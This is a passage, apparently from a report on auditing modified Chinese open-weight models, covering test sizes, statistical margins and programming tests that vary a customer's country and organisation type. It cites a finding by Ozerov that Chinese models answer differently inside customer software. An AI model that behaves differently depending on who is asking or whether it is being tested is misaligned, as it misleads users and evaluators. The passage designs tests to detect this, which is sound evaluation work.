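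The ability tests need to cover programming, mathematics, science, ordinary factual knowledge and writing in Chinese, and they need many questions. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after the change, the 95% range for the true difference is about 3.5 points either way, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The modified model could be 3 points worse without the test showing it. Asking both versions the same questions would narrow the range, as would adding more questions.

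The programming tests should vary the customer's country and type of organisation separately, on tasks that the laboratory chooses before seeing any results. The laboratory should also repeat part of the test inside the software that customers use, because Ozerov found that Chinese models answer differently there. Companies that build on Chinese weights, including several in Russia, could then see whether a modification works in the conditions where they would use it.
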